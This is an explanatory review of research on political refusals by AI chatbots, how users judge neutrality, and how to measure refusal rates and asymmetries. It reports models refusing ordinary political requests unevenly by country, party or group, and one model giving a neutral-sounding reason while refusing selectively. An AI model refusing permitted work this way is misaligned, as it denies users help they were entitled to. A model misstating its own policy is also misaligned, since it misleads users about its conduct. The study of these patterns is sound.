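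| What participants saw | Would share false headlines marked "FALSE" | Would share unmarked false headlines | Thought unmarked headlines had passed a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | – | 29.8% | – |
| "FALSE" marks only | 16.1% | 36.2% | 38.3% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" marks | 13.7% | 26.9% | 16.0% |

Marking the verified headlines removed the effect and slightly reversed it. When participants saw only "FALSE" marks, the absence of a warning increased sharing about as much as an explicit "TRUE" mark did in the third group.

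These participants had good reason to give unmarked headlines more credit, since on average they deserved it. In the group that saw only "FALSE" marks, 16 of the 20 unmarked headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. But the four unmarked false headlines got the extra credit too. The user with ten answers is in a similar position, because an inference that is reasonable for the whole group also gives undeserved credit to the cases the check missed.

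A small effect can matter if it applies to enough items. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would increase the spread of false news if they covered fewer than a third of false headlines. By the sharing experiment's figures, marking 30 of 100 false headlines would cut sharing by 13.7 percentage points for those 30 but raise it by 6.4 points for the other 70, which is slightly worse than marking none. Political refusals are much rarer than that in most current models, so if they affect how users see the other answers, they affect nearly everything the model writes.

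### Images without an AI label

Researchers have since found the same pattern with labels on AI-generated images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed twelve posts to 877 Instagram users in Germany. Six posts contained authentic news photographs, and six contained images generated or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants judged whether the event in each post had really happened.

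Labeling an image "AI-generated" lowered belief in it by 0.27 standard deviations, and labeling it "Misleading" lowered belief by 0.28. Among participants who saw labels, belief in the unlabeled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.014 to 0.100, so the effect is probably real but small.

It is less clear whether this increase misled anyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pawelczyk and colleagues found a statistically significant rise of 0.024 for authentic photographs and a rise of 0.011 for unlabeled AI images that could be due to chance. If only the authentic photographs gained, the labels helped people recognize real events. But the difference between the two rises was not significant either, and the researchers caution that their sample was too small to settle the question.

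A larger project, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, used political news posts in two survey experiments with 11,044 participants. Labeling only some of the AI-generated content again made unlabeled content seem more authentic. It also made people less willing to believe and share the labeled posts, even when the claims were true. The labels described only how an image had been made, but participants treated them as a comment on the story. Users could misread a safety filter's refusal in the same way.

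### When refusals could lend credit to answers

Occasional refusals might make a chatbot's other answers look more trustworthy, as warnings did for unmarked headlines. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would require several things of users.

Users would first have to notice the refusals, and someone who asks a chatbot about politics once a month may never see one. The effects were larger with the red stamp than with Facebook's subtler notice, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

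Users would also have to believe that the model refuses when it would otherwise have given a slanted or unreliable answer. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 draft answers are slanted. If the model withholds half of the slanted ones, 10 of the remaining 90 are slanted, and the share falls from 20% to 11%. If it instead withholds ten answers for unrelated reasons, such as a banned word in the question, the share should stay at about 20%. A fact-checker's warning states what is wrong with the headline, but a refusal often comes with a safety reason or no reason at all, and people who hear someone decline to take a side tend to suspect a hidden opinion rather than quality control.

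Users would also have to think the check is comprehensive. If they think the model screens only questions about elections, they learn nothing about the quality of an answer on immigration from the fact that the model gave one.

Finally, users would have to see no clearer sign of approval than the absence of a refusal. "TRUE" marks removed the benefit of having no warning, and links to sources might do the same in a chatbot. If users treat links as proof that someone has checked an answer, the model's refusals elsewhere might not increase their trust in an answer without links.

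Even if all this holds, it benefits the model that sometimes refuses. A model that never refuses is like the control group in the headline experiments, where no headline carried a warning, so the absence of one gave participants no information. The implied truth effect therefore doesn't support the idea that permissive models look less biased. If anything, it suggests that models that sometimes refuse do.

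A permissive model might still seem open by comparison if another chatbot has just refused the user's question. The headline and image experiments can't test this because each participant saw only one system of marks or labels.

### Why some users call chatbots unbiased

When users explain why they consider a chatbot unbiased, they mostly talk about its sources. In *Action, Ease & Personalization*, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 people in India and the United States for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organization. All used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news at least somewhat closely. They generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media, except for outlets they liked.

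Some interviewees worried that chatbots were biased, while others thought they were less biased than other sources. Several Americans in the second group reasoned that a chatbot draws on news outlets with different points of view. One said that chatbots "don't have an opinion". Many Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral aggregators, and one compared them to a library.

These reasons are about where the information comes from and what a chatbot is, and they would apply equally to a chatbot that often refused. But the interviews were about how people get information and news, so some interviewees may have had opinions about refusals and not mentioned them.

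One Indian interviewee came closer to linking frankness with neutrality. In a long debate with ChatGPT over whether Lionel Messi or Cristiano Ronaldo was the better footballer, they told it to be "blunt" and "unbiased" instead of diplomatic. They apparently thought an unbiased chatbot would pick a winner. This is a single case about football, but it shows that a user can treat a diplomatic answer as biased.

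Inferring neutrality from many sources has the same weakness as inferring it from ten answers. A list of varied outlets makes it less likely that a chatbot has copied one outlet's slant, but the chatbot may still rely much more on some of them than on others. One American interviewee noticed this and wanted to know what percentage of an answer came from each source, such as 70% from Fox News. Most interviewees did not check whether the linked articles supported the answer, and being able to check seemed to be enough for them.

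Larger surveys show a similar gap between people who use chatbots for news and people who don't. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Among the public as a whole, the figure is 20%, because 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week. By comparison, 37% of people trust most news most of the time.

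The gap doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it. People who already trust chatbots are more likely to try them for news, and those who are disappointed may stop. Someone can also trust a chatbot to get dates and names right and still think it leans left.

The survey suggests that people like getting an answer. When asked why they use chatbots for news, 35% of users chose the sense that they can get an answer to any question, fewer than chose depth or explanation (42%) or speed (39%). Getting an answer to any question could mean that the chatbot will discuss anything, or that it seems to know about everything. Either could lead people to find chatbots useful without necessarily seeing them as neutral.

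### How suspicion of bias affects persuasion

Users who wrongly conclude that a model is neutral may be easier for it to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the reverse by making people suspicious of a chatbot before they talked to it. The 2,144 American participants each believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and discussed one such claim with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

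Before the conversation, one group saw no message about bias. A second group read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, without being told in which direction. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the opposing party, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a conservative one. The fourth group read the same warning as the third, along with facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

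ChatGPT reduced participants' agreement with the mistaken claim by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when they saw no message beforehand. The reduction was 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings made ChatGPT 23% and 28% less persuasive. The share of people who abandoned the claim entirely was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% after the stronger warning.

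Participants who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, even though the two groups had read opposite things about the same model. Perceived bias can therefore change, and affect how people respond, without any change in the model.

The suggestion that the chatbot favored the other side had an effect, but the message about bias in no particular direction made no detectable difference. The experiment did not involve refusals. If they work in the same way, one-sided refusals would reduce a model's influence more than evenly spread ones.

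The study also doesn't show that a reputation for neutrality would make a chatbot more persuasive than usual. The comparison group had read nothing about bias, and most of its members had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. Evidence that ChatGPT was neutral might have made them more receptive, or it might have had no effect.

#### Labels that name a source

Telling people where a model comes from seems to matter less. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate a chatbot about government surveillance or the effects of social media. They introduced it either as DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or as ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's position.

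On average, participants moved about ten points towards the chatbot's position on a scale from 0 to 100, and the label did not significantly affect how far they moved. Before the debate, those whose chatbot was labelled Chinese trusted its intentions less (by 0.26 standard deviations) but trusted its competence just as much. After the debate, the two groups did not differ significantly in how objective they thought the chatbot had been.

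A difference in what participants were told helps reconcile the two experiments. DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that the chatbot was biased against their party, while Liu and colleagues named a country and left participants to infer any bias. Most apparently did not infer any, or no longer did by the end of the debate. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an earlier experiment with 1,601 Americans, similarly found that a policy message was about equally persuasive whether participants read that an AI model had written it, that a human expert had, or nothing about its author.

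Sample size may also explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues designed their study to detect effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. The stronger warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had an effect of about 0.22, so Liu and colleagues could have missed an effect of that size.

In three of Liu and colleagues' four groups, participants who rated the chatbot as more objective had moved further towards its position, after accounting for their initial views. But they gave these ratings after the debate, so it is hard to tell whether seeing the chatbot as objective made them change their minds, or whether being persuaded made them see it as objective.

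## How to count what a model declines to discuss

A lack of refusals is good evidence of neutrality only if models that refuse less also give less slanted answers. To test this, researchers need a reliable count of refusals, but small decisions about how to count them can change a model's refusal rate severalfold.

### Write the prompts in pairs

Someone studying ordinary political use should pick tasks that people usually bring to a chatbot, such as explaining a bill, drafting a letter to a senator or arguing one side of a debate. Prompts that every model answers, or that every model refuses, can't show differences between models.

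Each prompt then needs a counterpart that makes the same request for the opposing side. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) builds its prompts from interchangeable phrases. One prompt asks for a news article about climate change that focuses on mitigation and supports environmental policies, and its counterpart would ask for one that opposes them. Five genres, five aspects of each topic and five ways of stating the position give 125 possible prompts for each side.

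Some requests have no exact counterpart. A poem mocking the sitting president and one mocking the candidate who lost differ in more than party, because only the president holds power. Using many pairs with imbalances in different directions reduces this problem.

Comparisons of refusal rates should also keep the user the same. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that when prompts included a short biography of the user, the refusal rates of two Llama models varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's ideology or race, but by only 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education.

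### Repeat each prompt, and reword it

A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can get an answer one time and a refusal the next. The Oversight Board sent each of its prompts five times. Pan and Xu asked each of their questions 100 times in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026).

Repeats are useful, but 100 prompts sent five times each give much less information than 500 different prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to agree. New wordings usually add more than repeats. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the political position of a model's supposedly neutral passages varied mostly with the wording of the prompt, even when they removed the randomness from the model's replies. They measured content rather than refusals, but wording could easily affect refusals in the same way.

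Researchers also have to decide how to combine repeated conversations about the same topic. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had three simulated users ask about each of 38 topics. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of the 114 conversations, but it refused all three users on only 3 topics, or 7.9%. The 29.8% figure is closer to what a real user would experience, since most people ask once. When the simulated users argued with the models instead of asking for an opinion, refusals almost disappeared.

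### Sort the replies

Four categories cover most replies:

- **Complete:** the model does what the user asked.
- **Evasive:** the model replies at some length without doing the task. Hedges and partial compliance belong here.
- **Refused:** the model declines.
- **Blocked:** a filter outside the model stops the request or replaces the reply.

To explain a result, researchers need to distinguish requests blocked by a filter from requests the model refused. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe 2,371 political figures and used the form of each refusal to separate the two. An error message, or identical text in reply to many different questions, suggests a filter. They attributed the remaining refusals, which vary in wording, to the model's own training. Gemini refused more often with its default safety filters on than with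 most of them off, although the two runs also used different versions of Gemini.

Noels and colleagues also show how easily other replies can be mistaken for refusals. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that the name could mean an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut, and the automated classifier labeled this a refusal. Some other replies counted as refusals came from models that said they did not know the person.

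Whether a borderline reply counts as a refusal depends on the definition. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to people who want help gaining power or taking it from others. It counted a reply as a refusal only if nothing of substance in it advanced the user's goal, so partial help after a warning was not a refusal. The Oversight Board defined refusal more broadly. When it asked for a yes or no and the model gave both sides equal space without choosing, it counted the reply as a refusal. Its refusal figures for opinion questions therefore include many balanced answers.

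### Check the classifier against people

Most studies have too many replies for people to read, so researchers use another model to sort them. They should then have people label a fresh sample without seeing the model's labels. When the Oversight Board's reviewers did this for 390 replies, its classifiers matched their labels on 97%. The classifiers labeled 5 of 184 compliant replies as refusals and missed 5 of 206 refusals.

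That level of accuracy is adequate for measuring models that refuse often, but poor for models that rarely refuse. If a model refuses 2% of prompts, a classifier with the Board's error rates would catch nearly all of those refusals but also mislabel 2.7% of the other replies as refusals. The measured rate would be about 4.6%, more than double the true rate. For a model that refuses 34% of prompts, the measured rate would be about 35%. Researchers studying permissive models therefore need to check many of the replies that the classifier labeled as refusals.

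The classifier's errors should also be similar for both sides. If it mistakes conservative essays for refusals more often than liberal ones, the counts will show an asymmetry that the model doesn't have.

People do not always agree with one another either. The Board's reviewers agreed almost perfectly, probably because they had narrow criteria for each type of prompt. Martorell and colleagues' annotators, who applied one general definition to many kinds of request, agreed only moderately. The study's automated judge matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88% of 60 replies.

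### Report the asymmetry beside the overall rate

In this invented example, two models with the same refusal rate each receive 100 prompts from one side and 100 matched prompts from the other.

| | Side A refused | Side B refused | Overall rate | Asymmetry | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 0 points | −8 to 8 |
| Model 2 | 2 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 10% | 16 points | 8 to 24 |

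The interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. For two groups of *n* prompts with refusal rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, its approximate half-width is

1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

For Model 2, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.18 × 0.82)/100], or about 8 points, so Model 2 almost certainly favors side A. Model 1 may be perfectly even, or it may have an asymmetry of several points that 100 pairs are too few to reveal. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many pairs.

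The formula treats the two sides as unrelated samples, which loses some of the benefit of matching. A better method counts only the pairs in which the model refused one prompt and answered the other. If Model 2 never refused both prompts in a pair, it refused only side B's prompt in 18 pairs and only side A's in 2. Twenty flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about once in 2,500 tries. Martorell and colleagues turn such counts into a score by dividing their difference by their sum. Here the score is (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8, where 0 means no lean and 1 means that all the one-sided refusals fall on the same side.

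A score of this kind is especially useful for permissive models. A model that refuses 1% of prompts can have an asymmetry of at most 2 points, even if all its refusals fall on one side. Amayuelas and colleagues found a refusal rate close to this, confirming 790 refusals in about 74,000 replies across all the models they tested.

Averages can hide biases that point in opposite directions. When Martorell and colleagues swapped which party in a request was on the US side and which was on China's, average refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 points. But within each model, the cases where it treated the two versions differently leaned one way more than chance would explain. Opposite biases can also cancel out within one model. If it refuses to argue against both gun control and border restrictions, a comparison of left and right won't show either bias, so reports should also give results by topic.

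*Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models on international conflicts, shows how the two measures can differ. GPT-OSS-120B fully refused 21.1% of its prompts but refused just one of the two prompts in only 3.8% of pairs. Qwen3.5-397B refused half as many prompts (10.6%) but refused just one of the two in 12.2% of pairs. These figures don't show which country benefited, and one-sided refusals in both directions could still cancel out.

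Refusals also need to stay in the results. Some audits, including *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), treat them as missing answers when measuring a model's political stance.

### SpeechMap's league table

The best-known public count comes from SpeechMap, a volunteer project that asks models to write contentious political and social arguments and publishes all its data. Its main score is the share of requests that a model completes, so evasive replies lower the score as much as refusals do. Its latest available count covers about 569,000 replies from 269 models, which completed 64% of the requests, refused 28% and evaded 7%.

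SpeechMap also ranks developers by averaging their models' scores over six months, giving the most weight to recent releases. When it introduced this ranking, xAI was first of 19 developers, the French company Mistral was second, OpenAI was 16th and Anthropic was 18th. Mistral 3 Large had just set a record score of 98.1%, ahead of Grok 4 at 98%.

Scores can change quickly, even without a new model. Grok 4 Fast initially completed about 78% of the requests. After SpeechMap published that result, xAI changed the system prompt and asked for a retest. The score rose to 97.9% for the version that answers immediately and to 94.1% for the one that reasons first.

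Grok 4.20 showed the reverse order, completing 98.2% of requests when reasoning and only 62.6% when not. The lower rate reduced xAI's average enough for Mistral to take first place. SpeechMap suggests that a developer may have adjusted a model's behavior in only one of the two modes. Describing Grok 4.20 as permissive or restrictive could therefore be accurate for only one mode.

In the same update, SpeechMap switched the model that scores the replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o to xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The main reason was cost, which fell from $9.91 to $0.66 per model tested. In trials, most candidate replacements had agreed with GPT-4o on slightly less than 80% of a deliberately varied sample, and evasive replies were the hardest for them to label.

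The switch changed about 5% of all labels but barely moved the overall completion rate, from 63.8% to 63.6%. The rates for individual models changed more, although their replies were the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 27.1% to 20.8%, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini rose from 53.7% to 64.3%. Anthropic's developer score dropped from 42.9 to 39.3, which put it 20th.

A judge made by one of the ranked companies could favor that company's models. There is little sign that it helped xAI, whose score moved by no more than a point. But the choice of judge alone could account for a difference of a few points between two models on SpeechMap. The main score also doesn't show whether a model refused one side more than the other.

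### Refusing to criticize governments

In the Oversight Board's July 2026 study, the two "sides" were groups of countries. Five countries enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In March 2026, the Board sent ten models seven kinds of request about four leaders or institutions in each country. It used English throughout, connected from Australia and turned off the cloud providers' extra filters. It collected 13,524 replies.

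| Kind of request | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion on the authorities | 41% | 41% |
| Justification or satire involving violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the flyers and poems show a gap. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. The 95% interval is wide (2.8 to 27), partly because the study covers only ten countries.

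If the Board had asked only for opinions, it would have found no asymmetry. The Board suggests that refusals of opinion questions mostly reflect each developer's general policy on giving political views, which is the same for every country. Requests for a flyer seem to raise other concerns, such as the risk to protesters or the local law. A test of asymmetry therefore needs several kinds of task.

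The results for flyers and poems also varied greatly between models:

| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Llama 4 Maverick refused fewer of these requests overall than GPT-5.2 did, but its refusal rate differed much more between the two groups of countries. A ranking by overall refusal rate alone would put Llama 4 Maverick ahead despite this gap.

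The models' explanations did not reliably show which requests they would refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most requests for flyers criticizing Turkey's president, and in one refusal it cited a rule that covered any political figure "regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers criticizing Donald Trump and all five criticizing King Charles. Users who saw only the refusal could reasonably have thought the policy was neutral.

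The Board does not claim to know the cause. Restrictive laws may have shaped the text models learned from, or developers may have trained their models to be cautious. Speech laws do not easily explain the result for Taiwan, which has none of these restrictions in force but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Perhaps models are also cautious about disputes involving China.

Pan and Xu asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four models developed in China refused far more often than the five American models. BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

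Chinese companies must follow rules that restrict political content, but their models could also refuse more because of their training data or technical limitations. Pan and Xu tested these alternatives in two ways. First, they asked the same questions in English. All the models refused less, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Second, they compared the two groups on 30 less sensitive questions, and the gap shrank considerably. A general reluctance to answer would have affected those questions too.

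The evidence is still indirect, because Pan and Xu could not observe the same model with and without government regulation. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses a tighter control, comparing Chinese models' refusals of political requests with their refusals of equally severe nonpolitical requests.

Pan and Xu identified refusals by searching short replies for typical phrases. This takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it can miss long refusals and evasions. It also can't detect made-up answers, such as one Chinese model's reply that the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist, so Pan and Xu measured accuracy separately.

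### Refusals that protect some groups more than others

Refusal is sometimes the right reply. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 groups into each of 800 templates for hateful or demeaning requests, producing 32,800 prompts. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models.

The models more often refused to demean Mexicans than Americans, Canadians or French people. Among religious groups, they refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. Among sexual orientations, they refused least often for heterosexual people. GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender, but the other models refused more often for transgender people than for men or women.

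A developer could remove these asymmetries by refusing all such requests, which would raise the refusal rate and make the model fairer, or by refusing none. Readers cannot tell from the overall rate whether a model is fairer or is equally willing to insult everyone.

### Watching for changes

A single test soon goes out of date. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, which runs the same test biweekly. It asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each of 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. It also runs the passages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter.

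Repeating encyclopedia passages is an odd task, but the passages contain little opinion, abuse or misinformation, so a refusal is probably caused by the subject itself. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

The system also detected unannounced changes. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 started refusing passages about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail the pills. Dai and colleagues treat the timing as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence of a cause. A tester who had checked GPT-5 only in August would have missed the change.

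### Why the rates do not compare

Refusal rates from different studies look like measurements of the same thing, but they mostly reflect what the researchers asked for.

| Source | What the model had to do | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Repeat a Wikipedia passage on a social issue | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| Noels and colleagues | Describe a political figure | 3.3% on average |
| Martorell and colleagues | Help someone gain or remove power, or do an unrelated task that models often refuse | 1.3% to 35.2% |
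| Pan and Xu | Answer questions on Chinese politics, in Chinese | 0% to 60% |
| SpeechMap | Write a contentious argument | 28% on average |
| Oversight Board | Justify or satirize violence against the authorities | 92% to 94% |

The same model can look permissive in one study and restrictive in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the prompts in Anthropic's test, but 59% of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and poems about restrictive countries. DeepSeek refused about 36% of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, but no more than 3.9% of the Wikipedia passages, although the studies may have tested different versions of DeepSeek.

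Two valid tests can rank the same two models in opposite orders if their mixes of prompts differ. Suppose that Model X refuses 2% of factual questions and 30% of requests for protest flyers, while Model Y refuses 8% and 12%. If nine in ten prompts are factual questions and the rest are requests for flyers, X refuses 4.8% overall and Y refuses 8.4%, so X looks more permissive. If nine in ten are requests for flyers, X refuses 27.2% and Y refuses 11.6%, so the ranking reverses.

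Published results seem to conflict over which companies' models refuse most. xAI released most of the top-scoring models on SpeechMap, where OpenAI and Anthropic ranked far lower. But in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which used Anthropic's definition of a refusal, xAI's Grok 4.3 refused 10% of the requests, more than any other model tested. GPT-5.5 refused 1% and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3%. Differences between model versions may explain part of the reversal.

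Rankings are fairly consistent across types of request, though. Martorell and colleagues ranked their 24 models on four types, including one that had nothing to do with power. The correlations between pairs of rankings ranged from 0.61 to 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some models seem more reluctant in general, but all 24 received the same prompts, with the same settings and judge.

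## Why neither refusals nor answers can be scored as neutral by default

Many researchers who use refusals to study bias discard them or score them as neutral, and both choices can hide unequal treatment. The opposite mistake is to assume that an answer is neutral because the model did not refuse. Anyone who takes a low refusal rate as proof of neutrality makes this mistake, and so does a user who decides a model is neutral because it answered ten questions in a row.

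### Seven bias tests that missed a gap

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. The other asked what someone should do in matters such as housing assistance. Each set produced 360 responses, 120 per model.

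Two of the models never refused. In the first set, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 times when the person was American, a ratio of 2.15. In the second set, it refused 58 and 33 times out of 60, a ratio of 1.76.

Bias researchers often discard refusals before scoring, because "I can't assist with that request" gives them little to score. Kashif and colleagues did the same, then put the refusals back to see whether the gap would appear. None of their seven instruments detected it: two word lists, a toxic-comment classifier, and four language models acting as judges.

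Most instruments scored refusals as unbiased. The toxicity classifier flagged none of the 154 refusals, and a judge based on Mistral flagged one. Two judges based on Gemma flagged most responses in every group, so they could not distinguish between the groups.

Putting the refusals back can even make the group that the model refuses more often look better treated. In the first set, Llama answered 17 times about North Koreans and 40 times about Americans. If a judge finds 8 biased answers in each group, that is 47% of the answers about North Koreans and 20% of those about Americans. If the refusals count as unbiased responses, the rate becomes 8 in 60, or 13%, for both groups, which hides the differences in both biased answers and refusals.

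The real results moved in the same direction, but by less. Without refusals, the Llama judge flagged responses about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as responses about Americans in the first set. With refusals, the ratio fell to 2.03. The Mistral judge's ratio fell from 4.96 to 3.78.

One word list, HurtLex, looked like an exception only because the software had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex lists "can" as a hurtful word. Its ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.18 with that entry, but was 0.77 without it.

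A more accurate judge would not solve the problem. Each instrument scores one response at a time, and a single polite refusal gives no sign of unequal treatment unless someone compares refusals across groups. The Llama judge criticized the refusal itself as unfair in 10 of the 154 cases, but it had no information about which group the model refused more often.

Kashif and colleagues can't say how common such gaps are, because all the refusals came from one small model. Sanctions on North Korea, rather than nationality, may also have triggered Llama's refusals, but the scoring problem is the same whatever the cause.

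### What happens when a refusal scores 5 out of 10

Political audits often score refusals at the midpoint of the scale, as if the model had expressed a moderate view. The political scientist Joan Timoneda tested the effect of this scoring in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, using 7,500 scripted conversations with six models.

The scripted users differed only in the politics they revealed. On abortion, the five kinds of user ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the views the tested models expressed, from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The main result is a slope, the number of points a model's view moves towards the user's side with each step along the five-step political scale. A slope of zero means the model's view doesn't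 shift with the user's politics.

Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal whenever the model doesn't give its own view. This includes hedges and balanced answers, so "withheld view" is a more accurate name for the category here.

Suppose a model withholds its view in a share *r* of its replies, whoever the user is. When it does express a view, the average score is *a* + *bx*, where *x* runs from −2 for a strongly conservative user to +2 for a strongly liberal one. If withheld views score 5, the overall average is

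5*r* + (1 − *r*)(*a* + *bx*)

The slope is now (1 − *r*)*b* instead of *b*. If a model withholds its view 90% of the time, it will seem to follow its users only a tenth as much as it does when it states a view. The table compares this prediction with the measured results for abortion.

| Model | Views withheld | Slope of stated views | Predicted slope with withheld views at 5 | Measured slope with withheld views at 5 |
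|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The sixth model, Gemma 4, withheld its view every time, so it has no slope. The prediction is close for most of the others, but Mistral's measured slope is about twice as steep as predicted.

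The formula fails for Mistral because it assumes that a model withholds its view equally often from everyone. Mistral gave a view in 31% of its replies to strongly liberal users but only 9% of its replies to strongly conservative ones. Its views also leaned liberal for both groups, averaging about 8.35 and 6.65. With withheld views at 5, the averages are:

- **Strongly liberal users:** 5 + 0.31 × 3.35 = 6.04
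- **Strongly conservative users:** 5 + 0.09 × 1.65 = 5.15

The difference is 0.89 points over four steps, or 0.22 per step, close to the measured 0.20. If Mistral had given a view to 22% of each group, the difference would have been 0.09 per step. So more than half of the measured slope comes from which users got a view, and the rest from the content of those views.

Claude gave a view in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its replies to everyone else, which also breaks the formula's assumption. It still fits the formula, partly by luck, because the views it gave averaged close to 5, the same score assigned to replies without a view. The midpoint score therefore makes Claude look as if it treated all users alike.

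The formula fails by more in the conversations about Catalan independence. Grok withheld its view 70% of the time, so the formula predicts that its slope of 0.46 would shrink to 0.14, but the measured slope is 0.47. Grok gave a view in 56% of its replies to strong opponents of independence and 5% of its replies to strong supporters, and its views leaned against independence for every kind of user. Scoring the replies without a view at 5 makes it look as though Grok moderated its view for supporters, when it mostly didn't give them one.

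Midpoint scores can also exaggerate how much a model's views change. On climate change, where 10 means agreement with the scientific consensus, Gemma's stated views had a slope of only 0.20. But it took a position in little more than half of its replies to skeptics and in nearly all of its replies to other users. Scoring the replies that took no position at 5 raises the slope to 0.69, as if Gemma had told many skeptics that the evidence was evenly balanced.

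Scoring withheld views as 5 can also hide a change between versions. On abortion, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72 under this scoring, so little seemed to have changed. But the views that Grok 3 did give strongly liberal users averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often the user had pressed for an answer.

A model may also take sides before it declines to give a view. Timoneda had the judges score the replies to the four statements in which users revealed their politics. By the last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. DeepSeek then declined to give most of these users a view on whether abortion should be legal. Scoring that reply as neutral would leave out what DeepSeek had already told them.

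### Reporting refusals separately

Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias in the answers that the model did give. They would also count answers that open with a disclaimer separately. In their first set, 28 of 160 answers about Americans began with a reminder that the model was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. The models hedged more about Americans but refused more about North Koreans, so putting hedged answers and refusals in a single category would have obscured the difference.

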